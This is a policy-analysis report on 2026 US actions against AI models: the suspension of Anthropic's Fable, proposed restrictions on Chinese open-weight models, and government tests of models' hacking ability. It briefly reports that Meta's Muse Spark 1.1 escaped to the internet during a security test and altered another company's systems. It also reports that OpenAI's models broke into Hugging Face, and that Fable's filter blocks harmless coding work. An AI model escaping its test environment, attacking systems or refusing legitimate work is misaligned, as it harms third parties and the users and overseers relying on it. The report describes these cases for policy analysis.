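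Companies can turn to the courts, although Cato says they have no way to do so. Legion sued over the export controls, and Anthropic won two rulings over one of the Pentagon's designations. But lawsuits are slow, and a company that depends on officials for its next launch has good reason not to sue. HSF Kramer (2026) advises businesses in Anthropic's position to consider negotiating, since that may bring faster and better results. This is sensible advice for a single company, but if every company follows it, the courts will rarely define the government's powers.

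The law professors Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman use the term "presidential regulation", which suits these events because the White House and a few senior officials settled each case by telephone and private letter. As early as 18 June, members of Congress from both parties asked in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Liccardo, Obernolte and colleagues, 2026) whether other AI developers had received such letters and whether Commerce would write a general rule with public comment.

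### The case for emergency powers

A government may sometimes need to act before it can write a rule. A closed model can reach hundreds of millions of people within days, while a rulemaking usually takes months. If testers discovered days after release that a model would help anyone disable a power grid, few people would want officials to wait for public comment before restricting it. The Center for American Progress accepts this and thinks the action over Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict a model, with public disclosure and court review.

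Anthropic also wants the government to have such a power. A few days before the letter, Amodei published an essay saying that the government should be able to block a dangerous model. *Did Anthropic Ask For This?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that the company asked for what it got. This is only partly right, because Amodei's proposal required a third-party assessment and protection against political favouritism, and there was no public sign that Anthropic got either. Still, anyone who asks for a power to block models should expect officials to use it at a bad time and on evidence that the developer finds weak.

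The Civitas Institute replies that the president has no legal basis for vetting models before release. It cites the Supreme Court's 1952 decision against President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War. This is a good objection to a president acting without Congress, but not to a statute, since Congress can grant powers that a president lacks.

A statute would not necessarily have brought Fable back sooner. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could last 45 days, and the whole suspension lasted about 18, so it could have ended before any hearing. The main benefit would have been a legal standard. Lutnick would have had to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", and software flaws that several weaker models could also find seem unlikely to have met that test.

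### Capture or leverage

The June letter doesn't fit the usual account of capture, in which an industry seeks and gets a policy that favours it. The government withdrew a leading company's best product just after the company had filed for a stock-market listing, then delayed its main rival's. By the end of June, executives who had backed Trump's promise of deregulation were asking for formal rules, according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026).

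Executive leverage describes the events better, though how well depends on what the term means. The remarks of Kessler and Michael are direct evidence that officials use the threat of export controls to get cooperation that no law requires. There is much less support for the claim that officials used the June letter to retaliate against Anthropic. Using the threat to get cooperation is enough to justify concern about the arrangement, because the next administration could make the same threat and might do so for other purposes.

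Industry influence is easier to find in the shorter review period and the accord. The shorter review period fits corrosive capture fairly well, since companies asked for a weaker measure and got most of what they wanted. But 30 days may be enough to test a model for hacking ability, in which case the public lost little. The accord also fits, at least in its result, because it left the companies to supervise themselves while demand for regulation was growing. There is no record of why officials agreed to either.

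Leverage could also turn into capture. Officials will need a company's help to test its models, and CAISI's operating budget in July was $15 million, while one think tank estimated that it needs $84 million a year. Anthropic has offered computing power, staff and evaluations that the government could use on other companies' models. Even if the offer is generous, accepting it could make Anthropic's view of what is dangerous the standard for its competitors.

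### Measuring the harm

The export controls probably did far less financial damage to Anthropic than Fortune suggested in June, when it described them as an existential threat to the company. Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year in May, so it would have earned roughly $2.3 billion from all its products during the 18-day suspension. Its other models stayed available, and Fable had been on sale for only three days. If Fable would have brought in a tenth of that revenue, and half of its users switched to another Anthropic model, the loss would have been about $116 million, or 0.25% of a year's revenue. Those two fractions are guesses, but they would have to be very wrong for the suspension to have threatened the company's survival.

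Some commentators point to a larger loss for American AI, most of which the suspension can't explain because it began only on 12 June. On OpenRouter, a service that sends developers' requests to many different models, the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55 percent in January to 33 percent in June, Dawn reports. Chinese models had already held at least 30 percent of OpenRouter's enterprise use in every week since 8 February. *Chinese AI Models Now Capture Up to 46%* (Park, 2026), which reports that figure, attributes it to prices 60 to 90 percent lower.

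The three American companies' use can grow even as their share falls. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026) reports that OpenRouter's total volume nearly tripled after March, mostly because of cheap Chinese models. Suppose that volume tripled between January and June, from 100 units to 300. The American companies' use would have grown 80 percent, from 55 units to 99. OpenRouter's figures also leave out customers who buy directly from a laboratory, and its users can change models more easily than most. Detecting an effect of the suspension would require weekly figures that show a sudden drop after 12 June and some recovery in July.

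The loss of trust abroad may matter more, but nobody has measured it. In early June, after weeks of negotiation, Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos, and the EU lost it within days. At the G7 summit that month, President Macron of France warned that America's ability to "turn off the switch" overnight would harm American AI companies and the economies that rely on them. The Congressional Research Service reports that the suspension renewed efforts in other countries to depend less on American technology. Such efforts take years to affect sales, and some began before the suspension.

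Fable users also face a small ongoing inconvenience. Anthropic itself says the filter that satisfied the government blocks harmless requests during routine coding and debugging more often than the old one did.

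## The feared ban on open-weight models in 2026

The Fable suspension also alarmed people who build and use open-weight models, although it covered only closed ones. They feared that if officials could take an American company's product off the market within a day, they might try something similar against models that anyone can download. By early December the government had not banned open-weight models, but senior officials had considered several narrower restrictions.

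### The June warning

Within days of the suspension, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, and Kevin Xu warned in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* that future actions could "inadvertently or intentionally regulate or even ban open source". They cited the June executive order, a proposal in Congress and the suspension itself as signs that Washington wanted to regulate AI. None of these banned open weights, so the warning was a prediction based on the political mood.

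Much of Lambert and Xu's case is about competition. They call Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly and say that open-weight models, many of them Chinese, are the only alternative for start-ups that can't afford the duopoly's prices. Restricting those models, they argue, would hurt American users while the rest of the world kept using them. They also point out that a model running on a company's own servers sends no data to its developer, which addresses one common worry about Chinese technology.

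Their safety argument is weaker. They think open models are safer because more engineers can find and fix the faults. That works for ordinary source code, which a programmer can read line by line. Nobody can read billions of weights that way, so a hidden behaviour could survive many inspections. Semafor reported that Senator Tom Cotton raised this problem in a July letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Cotton wanted the government to stop its agencies and contractors from using Chinese models.

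### Kimi K3 and the talk of sanctions

On 16 July Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released its Kimi K3 model and promised to publish the weights on 27 July. Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), though government testers found it well behind the leading models in hacking ability.

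Four days later, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the administration might ban the best Chinese models. It also described four milder restrictions that officials had considered in 2025:

- The Commerce Department considered adding Chinese AI laboratories to the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may supply to the companies on it.
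- The National Security Agency and a White House cyber office considered publishing an advisory that would have discouraged American companies from using Chinese models.
- The White House considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.
- The Commerce Department circulated draft rules that would have used its powers over supply chains against Chinese open-weight models.

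Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked all four. Some of those officials had left by July 2026, and K3 gave the remaining supporters of restrictions a new argument.

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Fable on an industrial scale. Kratsios had promised a crackdown on such copying in April (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*). Within hours of the July accusation, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for companies whose distillation amounted to theft.

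Distilling Fable can't easily explain all of K3. The public had access to Fable for only about 18 days before K3 appeared, three in June and fifteen in July. That may be long enough to improve a nearly finished model, but hardly long enough to build one with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026), Dean Ball, who now works for OpenAI, also doubted that distillation could explain K3's performance. OpenAI complains about distillation, so Ball had little commercial reason to play it down.

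Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, argues that a ban on open weights would not address the conduct the government complained about. Kratsios accused Moonshot of evading the controls on access to Fable and of using Nvidia servers in Thailand in violation of American export rules. Moonshot could have done both without releasing K3's weights.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly wanted

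The New York Times later reported that Bessent, Lutnick and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had debated for weeks whether to intervene. Five of the newspaper's sources said the options included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the makers of Chinese open models, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. The Decoder's earlier *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* says the White House preferred to act against particular models.

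The New York Times also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions on their Chinese rivals. One source told Axios that every three to five months, leading laboratories or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open-source models. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he had not been involved in any conversation with the administration about banning Chinese open models, though his denial did not cover his colleagues.

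These reports are credible evidence that the two companies wanted something done about Chinese models, but they don't show exactly what. "Restrictions" could mean a ban on using the models, or tighter chip controls and action against distillation, both of which Anthropic openly requests. The claim about regular proposals for a ban comes from a single anonymous source, who may have been describing the companies' allies.

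### The letter of 24 July

Two days after Kratsios's accusation, Nvidia, Microsoft, Palantir and 22 other companies published an open letter defending open weights. Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared it in his first post on X. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed.

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) acknowledges that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. It still opposes a ban, because defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers' and because a few closed models would be single points of failure. The signatories ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions". They distinguish ordinary distillation from unlawful copying, and accept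 targeted legal remedies for the latter.

A case from the same month supports their argument about defenders. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with closed frontier models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work. It instead ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own hardware. Uren reports that the model helped investigators work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Closed-model companies could reduce this problem by giving vetted defenders a less restricted version, but Hugging Face didn't have one at the time.

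Many signatories had money at stake. Nvidia sells more chips if thousands of companies run their own models, and Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their cloud services. The State of AI describes two of the signatories, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation, as nonprofits with no commercial stake, but the Linux Foundation depends partly on fees from technology companies. Start-ups had published their own letter on 22 July, signed by the investor Y Combinator and 178 others. It cited a survey Y Combinator had run among founders in its own network. Nearly half of those who responded used open-weight models in their products, according to the Atlantic Council, but the figure may not hold for start-ups in general.

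OpenAI did not sign at first, but *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) lists it as a later signer. Even if the company was lobbying against Chinese models at the same time, signing was not necessarily hypocritical. The letter defends open weights in general, accepts action against unlawful copying and doesn't contain the word "China", so a company could agree with all of it and still ask the government to sanction Moonshot. Leaving out China probably made it easier to recruit signatories, but it also meant that the letter opposed a total ban on open weights while officials were mainly discussing measures against Chinese developers.

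### Amodei's reply

Anthropic did not sign, and on 27 July it published a reply in which Dario Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He argued that stopping American businesses from using them would not make anyone safer, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. Such a restriction would protect AI companies from competition, which he said had never been his goal.

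Amodei asked for three other measures: tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The first two would not ban any model, but they could reduce the supply of open ones, since many of the best open models come from Chinese labs that need American chips. Anthropic would gain commercially from that, though Amodei says his reason is that he fears an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI.

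Amodei slightly overstated the letter's claims. He rejected its supposed claims that open weights "necessarily" make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access "necessarily" helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories wrote that open models broaden defensive capability and let many researchers develop safeguards, but they did not say that defenders would gain more than attackers. They also wrote that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety. Amodei's underlying point is still good, because the balance between attackers and defenders could differ between fields. A defender with a capable model can repair software quickly, but vaccinating a population against a new virus takes far longer than releasing the virus.

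### When a test works like a ban

*Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, notes that a rich laboratory can handle mandatory testing more easily than a small open-source team. Amodei would exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities. The firm calls this the right structure but doesn't think AI laboratories should set the thresholds alone.

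Even with an exemption for small developers, a rule that sets the same test for open and closed models would limit how capable a published model could be. Suppose two companies build equally capable models, either of which could substantially help someone make a biological weapon. The closed developer adds a filter, monitors its users and passes the test. The open developer adds the same filter but fails, because the testers disregard a filter that anyone can remove from a downloaded copy.

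That limit might be justified, since the open model in this example is more dangerous. But people who support mandatory testing should admit that it would forbid some open releases. Amodei's July reply doesn't say what should happen to a model that fails, but his November proposals would let the government block it. MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that reviews are ineffective unless the government bans models that fail them. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* similarly suggests allowing only models that pass into the American market.

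Amodei opposes banning open-weight models as a category, but his policy could ban particular models that fail the test. Critics leave out the test when they call the policy a ban on open weights, and defenders who say it has nothing to do with a ban don't mention the consequences of failing.

### The August exemption

On 4 August White House officials told the leading AI companies that the new testing framework would not cover open-weight models, including Chinese ones. The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* called this a setback for Amodei. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) describes a somewhat narrower provision, under which the framework doesn't restrict open models after their release. That would still let officials test an open model before its release. The framework is secret, so outsiders can't tell which account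 is right.

Leaving out Chinese models made practical sense, because the framework depends on companies wanting the government's goodwill, and Moonshot has little reason to seek it. But this doesn't explain why officials would leave out American open models. MacCarthy gives the example of Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. If the exemption is as broad as it appears, publishing the weights would exempt the new model from review, even though nobody could recall it afterwards.

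The exemption also did not settle the dispute over Chinese models. Officials could still restrict them through sanctions, the Entity List or procurement rules, and Axios reported that officials were discussing Chinese models separately.

### The House report and the December appeal

In September a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones advanced in Congress, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). On 20 November the Republican chairmen of the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation. In the foreword, they compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace. They think AI models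 will be harder to remove, because companies can modify and rename them and build them into other products without disclosing their origin.

The chairmen recommend banning Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* adds that the chairmen would bar recipients of federal cybersecurity grants from spending the money on such models. These measures would not prohibit an ordinary company from using a Chinese model for its own business. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the 12 recommendations also include an American open-weight initiative. The closed laboratories would gain little from this initiative, since it would give them a new cheap competitor.

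The evidence of risk is uneven. In *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, Uren (2026) calls the report "a bit handwavy" about the dangers to companies, because its warning that ordinary evaluations may miss problems applies to every AI system. DoorDash, one of the companies under investigation, told the committees that it treats everything a model produces as untrusted. The evidence of dependence is better. In August, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, processed 60 percent of the text in American requests through the routing service OpenRouter.

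The recommendations have no legal force, and the two chairmen will lose their posts when Democrats take control of the House in January. Industry groups still took the threat seriously. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, arguing that they lower AI costs across many industries (Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Congress may act on chips first. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that both parties are pushing for stricter chip export controls in the year-end defence bill.

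### What a ban could legally reach

Export rules are poorly suited to controlling a model that is already public, because they generally exclude "published" information. Lawfare notes that information must meet specific criteria to count as published, such as general availability to the public. An official who wanted to stop an American open release would therefore have to act before publication, perhaps with a private letter like the one Lutnick sent to Anthropic. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that the rules can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

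Adding a Chinese laboratory to the Entity List would also limit Americans' access to its models less than many people assumed. Stout argues that a listing restricts exports to the laboratory and doesn't stop Americans from downloading what it publishes. Stout was responding to an Axios report that a listing would effectively cut off that access without a licence. Zhipu, which makes GLM 5.2, was already listed when Hugging Face used its model in July, which supports Stout's reading. A cautious company might still avoid a listed developer's models to protect its reputation.

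Sanctions could go further. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president block dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency, but it exempts "informational materials". In 2020, courts relied partly on that exemption when they blocked President Trump's restrictions on the video app TikTok. A company that wanted to keep using a sanctioned developer's weights could argue that a file of numbers is information, and the government could answer that a model is a working tool. No court has decided whether the exemption covers model weights.

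Even if the exemption protects free downloads, it probably wouldn't protect payments for services. The House chairmen report that new licences for Chinese models require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Sanctions on the developer could make it illegal to sign such an agreement. Some of the biggest American customers could then lose any lawful way to use the model, even though hobbyists could still download it for free.

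Free-speech law offers less certain protection. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections. Daniel Bernstein's victory in the 1990s encryption dispute helps publishers, but his case concerned source code, which expresses ideas that programmers can read, and weights mostly don't. Even if weights count as speech, the government might still be able to restrict them. In 2001 a federal appeals court accepted that computer code is speech but upheld an order barring a website from posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did.

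Congress has more power than the president to restrict Chinese models. In 2024 it passed a law that barred app stores and hosting companies from distributing TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025. Congress could write a similar law against hosting Chinese models. But the Court relied on the danger that China would collect Americans' data through the app, and a model downloaded to an American server doesn't send data to China, so the government would need a different justification, such as hidden backdoors or dangerous abilities.

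Controls on hosting could be effective against the largest models. Critics of a ban are right that anyone can download published weights within minutes, but most users would have to rent chips from a cloud company to run a model as large as K3. Its 2.8 trillion parameters fill 1,400 gigabytes even at half a byte each, so running it takes 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece. MacCarthy points out that American law can reach Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Hosting controls would have much less effect on a foreign government or a well-funded criminal group, and almost none on small models that run on a laptop.

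The government has the most freedom to restrict what it buys. The Department of Homeland Security has already excluded DeepSeek's technology from federal civilian agencies. The effect of a wider rule would depend on whether it covered only contractors' federal work or all their work. Suppose a software company earns $50 million a year, $3 million of it from federal contracts, and saves $4 million by using a Chinese model. If the ban covers only federal work, the company replaces the model for 6 percent of its business and loses about $240,000 of the savings. If the ban covers the whole company, it would lose less by giving up the federal contracts than by giving up the model. Congress chose the broader approach for Huawei equipment in 2018. The House chairmen's recommendation on "federal contract work" seems narrower, while Cotton's call to stop contractors from using Chinese models could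 mean either.

### How the warnings turned out

| Warning | What had happened by early December |
|---|---|
| Lambert and Xu, June: government action could regulate or ban open source | No ban, though officials considered limits on Chinese models |
| Axios, 20 July: the administration could ban leading Chinese models | Other reporting confirmed the discussions, but no ban followed |
| A source in the same Axios report: pressure would come through procurement rules, Entity List threats and publicity | Broadly accurate so far |
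| David Sacks, 19 July: the closed laboratories want the government to eliminate open competition | Unproven, and contrary to Anthropic's public position |
| Uren, 24 July: new Entity List designations seemed certain | None by mid-October |

Warnings were most accurate when they described what officials were considering, and least accurate when they treated a threat as a decision. Bessent had said Entity List designations were "on the table", which an official might say either before making them or to avoid having to. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, found in mid-October that no designations had followed the distillation allegations. In early December anyone could still download a newer Kimi model, K3.1 Pro, from Hugging Face, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps*.

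Lambert and Xu's warning of a possible ban on open-weight models was premature but reasonable. Within weeks, senior officials were discussing a narrower version aimed at Chinese developers. There is no good evidence that the administration seriously considered a ban on all open-weight models, which would also have covered those from Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI.

Sacks's charge goes well beyond the evidence, at least for Anthropic. Anonymous reports make it fairly likely that the company lobbied for limits that would hurt Chinese competitors. But Sacks's word "eliminate" implies a ban, and Amodei publicly rejected a ban within days, giving reasons that would be awkward to take back. A leaked proposal asking officials to stop American companies from using open models would show that Sacks was right, but nobody has published one.

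American users could also lose access because of a decision by the Chinese government. Both Uren and the House Committee on Homeland Security mention reports that China has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Nobody could recall the weights that are already public, but American companies would stop getting better ones from China.

### Whether the protest averted restrictions

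The New York Times reported that the administration changed course after an outcry from Silicon Valley and began to focus on making American models more competitive. MacCarthy also attributes the August exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association. Officials inside the administration had blocked the 2025 proposals without any public campaign. Some of them had since left, so opponents of restrictions needed outside pressure more in 2026, which makes this explanation more plausible.

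The timing suggests that the protest wasn't the only cause. Kratsios was already defending open models and legitimate distillation on 22 July, two days before the big companies published their letter. Industry officials also expected no harsh measures before Chinese leader Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, due in September. If the visit had been the only obstacle, restrictions might have followed soon after it, but Zhou still found none in mid-October. That is weak evidence that something more lasting held officials back, which could just as easily have been legal doubts or the coming midterm elections as the protest.

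The protest probably helped to delay restrictions on Chinese models, though nobody outside the White House can say how much. Lambert and Xu's essay probably made little difference, since every outlet they offered it to rejected it. The companies that signed the July letter had far better access to officials. Stigler's theory predicts this kind of result, because the businesses that a barrier would have hurt were large and well organised. If Anthropic and OpenAI did seek a ban, they failed to get one.

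The campaign's effect on safety testing is more troubling. The July letter opposed prohibition and premature restrictions, but its signatories also endorsed "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation". Huang likewise wrote in his December statement that the use of open and closed models should come with rigorous evaluation and appropriate safeguards. The White House exempted open-weight models from its review, which gave the industry more than the signatories or Huang had asked for.

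## Tests of the risk and capability of open-weight models

A safety rule that protects Anthropic and OpenAI from cheaper competitors can still be good for the public if its benefit, B in Moss and Carpenter's inequality, outweighs both the cost of the rule and the loss from capture. For a restriction on open-weight models, B is the harm that people would do with those models and could not do otherwise. Tests of the models, unlike lobbying records or the text of a bill, provide some evidence of its size, and American and British government testers have now run several.

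### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a model is the risk it adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools. In its simplest form:

marginal risk = expected harm with the model − expected harm without it

The US testing centre CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Kimi K3, the Chinese model that prompted talk of sanctions in July, before Moonshot published its weights. They had the model attack a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts.

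Suppose a criminal gang has broken into the networks of 100 small, badly protected companies and leaves the rest of each attack to a model. If K3 does as well as it did in the test, the gang takes over 10 of the networks, compared with 2 using its previous tools. If each takeover costs the victim $500,000, the gang does $5 million of damage with K3 and $1 million without it, so K3's marginal risk is $4 million. If defenders also use K3 and prevent $1 million of damage elsewhere, the net figure is $3 million. Only the success rate of one in ten comes from the test. The other numbers are guesses, and they affect the result just as much.

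The result depends heavily on what the gang could have used instead. K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released a month earlier by the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu). K3 therefore added six steps for an attacker who already had GLM-5.2. The best American closed models averaged 28.5 steps, so an attacker with unrestricted access to one of them would gain little from K3. But the testers had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards, which the public can't do. How much K3 adds therefore depends partly on how well the American companies' safeguards work.

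An attacker can also hire an expert, whose time would cost $2,000 for 20 hours at $100 an hour. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a full run with GLM-5.2 costs about $46. If K3 cost the same, the ten runs needed on average for one success would cost $460. Using a model would also spare the attacker from having to find an expert willing to commit a crime, which may matter more than the money saved.

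Comparing each model only with the one before can hide a large cumulative increase in risk. If ten successive releases each raise expected damage by 10 percent, each increase looks minor, but together they raise it by about 160 percent. OpenAI made this sort of comparison before it released its gpt-oss models in 2025. It trained a version to perform malicious tasks, concluded that the model was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing ones, and published the weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that the baseline for this test keeps changing. Measuring every model against the tools available on one fixed date would solve that problem, but it would also count against each new model abilities that earlier models had already spread.

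Marginal risk became central to the dispute in 2024. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) reviewed research on several kinds of misuse and found it insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models. That July, the US Commerce Department similarly concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights at the time but did not rule out future restrictions either. It recommended that the government keep monitoring.

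Both documents were about much weaker models. Their conclusion is out of date for hacking ability, which government testers now measure repeatedly and compare with earlier models. It still holds for actual damage, because nobody has published a good estimate of how much crime open weights have added. It largely holds for biology, where the public evidence is thin.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

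In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had examined. CAISI (2026) models the odds of solving a task as a function of the model's ability and the task's difficulty, and reports ability on a scale where every 200 points triple those odds. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, a difference that multiplies the odds by about 12. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

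CAISI then found that DeepSeek's model had about the same ability as an older American model, GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. By DeepSeek's own figures, the lag was only about two months. DeepSeek had chosen which tests to report, whereas CAISI fixed its list beforehand and included tests that developers could not practise on. On GPQA, a public set of hard science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, the scores were 44 and 78.

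GLM-5.2, released in June, did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates its overall ability on par with GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and its hacking ability on par with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI similarly found that it lagged by four months on 70 short hacking tasks and by nearly seven months on the simulated company network. The open models AISI tested in 2025 had trailed by 6 to 10 months, so the gap had narrowed.

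Estimates of the lag in general ability also tend towards four months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in May that the best open models had trailed by an average of four months since January. Mozilla's September estimate was a little over four months. According to NeuronFeed, Mozilla's report also gives a four-point gap on a widely used index of model ability, with Kimi K3 at 57 and Claude Opus 5 at 61.

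A small gap on an index can hide larger gaps on particular kinds of work. In the same Mozilla report, Anthropic's Fable 5 leads K3 by 92 points on expert-graded professional tasks. If the points work as they do in chess ratings, experts would prefer Fable's work about 63 percent of the time. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites an earlier edition of the report for a gap of 3 percent "by some measures". But Carey's *Mozilla Report* notes that on the hardest agent test in that edition, the best open model scored 67.9 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 83.4 percent. The open model therefore failed almost twice as often.

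Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. CAISI estimated in September that the model's hacking ability was about four months behind the American frontier (reported in Kumari 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). A month later, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the same model's lag at 6 to 7 months. The Decoder reported that a Lyptus Research study of earlier models found a lag of 5.7 months.

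| Who estimated | Open-weight model | What they measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, cited by CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tests DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open models, January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
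| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | Best open models, September 2026 | General ability | A little over 4 months |
| CAISI, cited by Kumari | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the tests. A test can't separate good models when they all score above 90 percent. Developers may also have trained their models on public test questions. Z.ai described GLM-5.2 as roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a programming test that CAISI wrote.

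The estimated lag also depends on the statistical rule used. Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5 percent of simulated repetitions. Under a stricter rule that requires the open model's best-estimate score to be higher, the average lag grows from four months to six. Another method, used in *How far behind are open models?*, records when open and closed models first passed each score on a test. It has to leave out scores that no open model has reached yet, so it can miss the cases in which open models are furthest behind.

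Open models can be only a few months behind closed models and still be far less capable if the closed models have just made a large jump. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in June that GLM-5.2, with an index score of 51, matched a closed model only 3.4 months older. The best closed model at the time scored 60.

Results also depend on how many tokens a model can use. In Lyptus Research's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could handle hacking tasks that take a person about 3 hours when it had a budget of two million tokens, and about 10.5 hours with ten million. Tests that give every model a small budget may therefore underestimate what an attacker could do with a larger one. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

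Finally, testers have to decide which closed models to compare an open-weight model with. CAISI's comparison for GLM-5.3 included American models that were available only to vetted users. That is the right way to judge who is ahead in technology, but to judge what criminals can do, it would be better to compare GLM-5.3 with the closed models they can use, which have safeguards on and a company monitoring the account.

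### Hacking ability and general scores

Kimi K3 came close to the best closed models on general indexes but not in hacking. Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser and measures how far it can get towards a working attack. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running its own code on the target, while the leading models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. GLM-5.2, by contrast, was closer to the frontier in hacking than overall.

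One reason is that hacking combines several skills. Epoch AI points out that an attacker has to find a weakness and then design an exploit for it, and a model can be much better at one than the other. A long attack also requires a model to keep to a plan for many hours. When a model stalls halfway through a simulated network, AISI can't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of its plan. A general index made mostly of science, mathematics and ordinary programming would measure little of a model's hacking skill or its ability to keep to a long plan.

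*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, June 2026) argued that open models had made it pointless to debate restricting Anthropic's Mythos. This is an argument about marginal risk, since holding back a closed model achieves nothing if anyone can download an equivalent. The argument was premature, because the joint tests of K3 in July still found a large gap between open models and the best closed ones.

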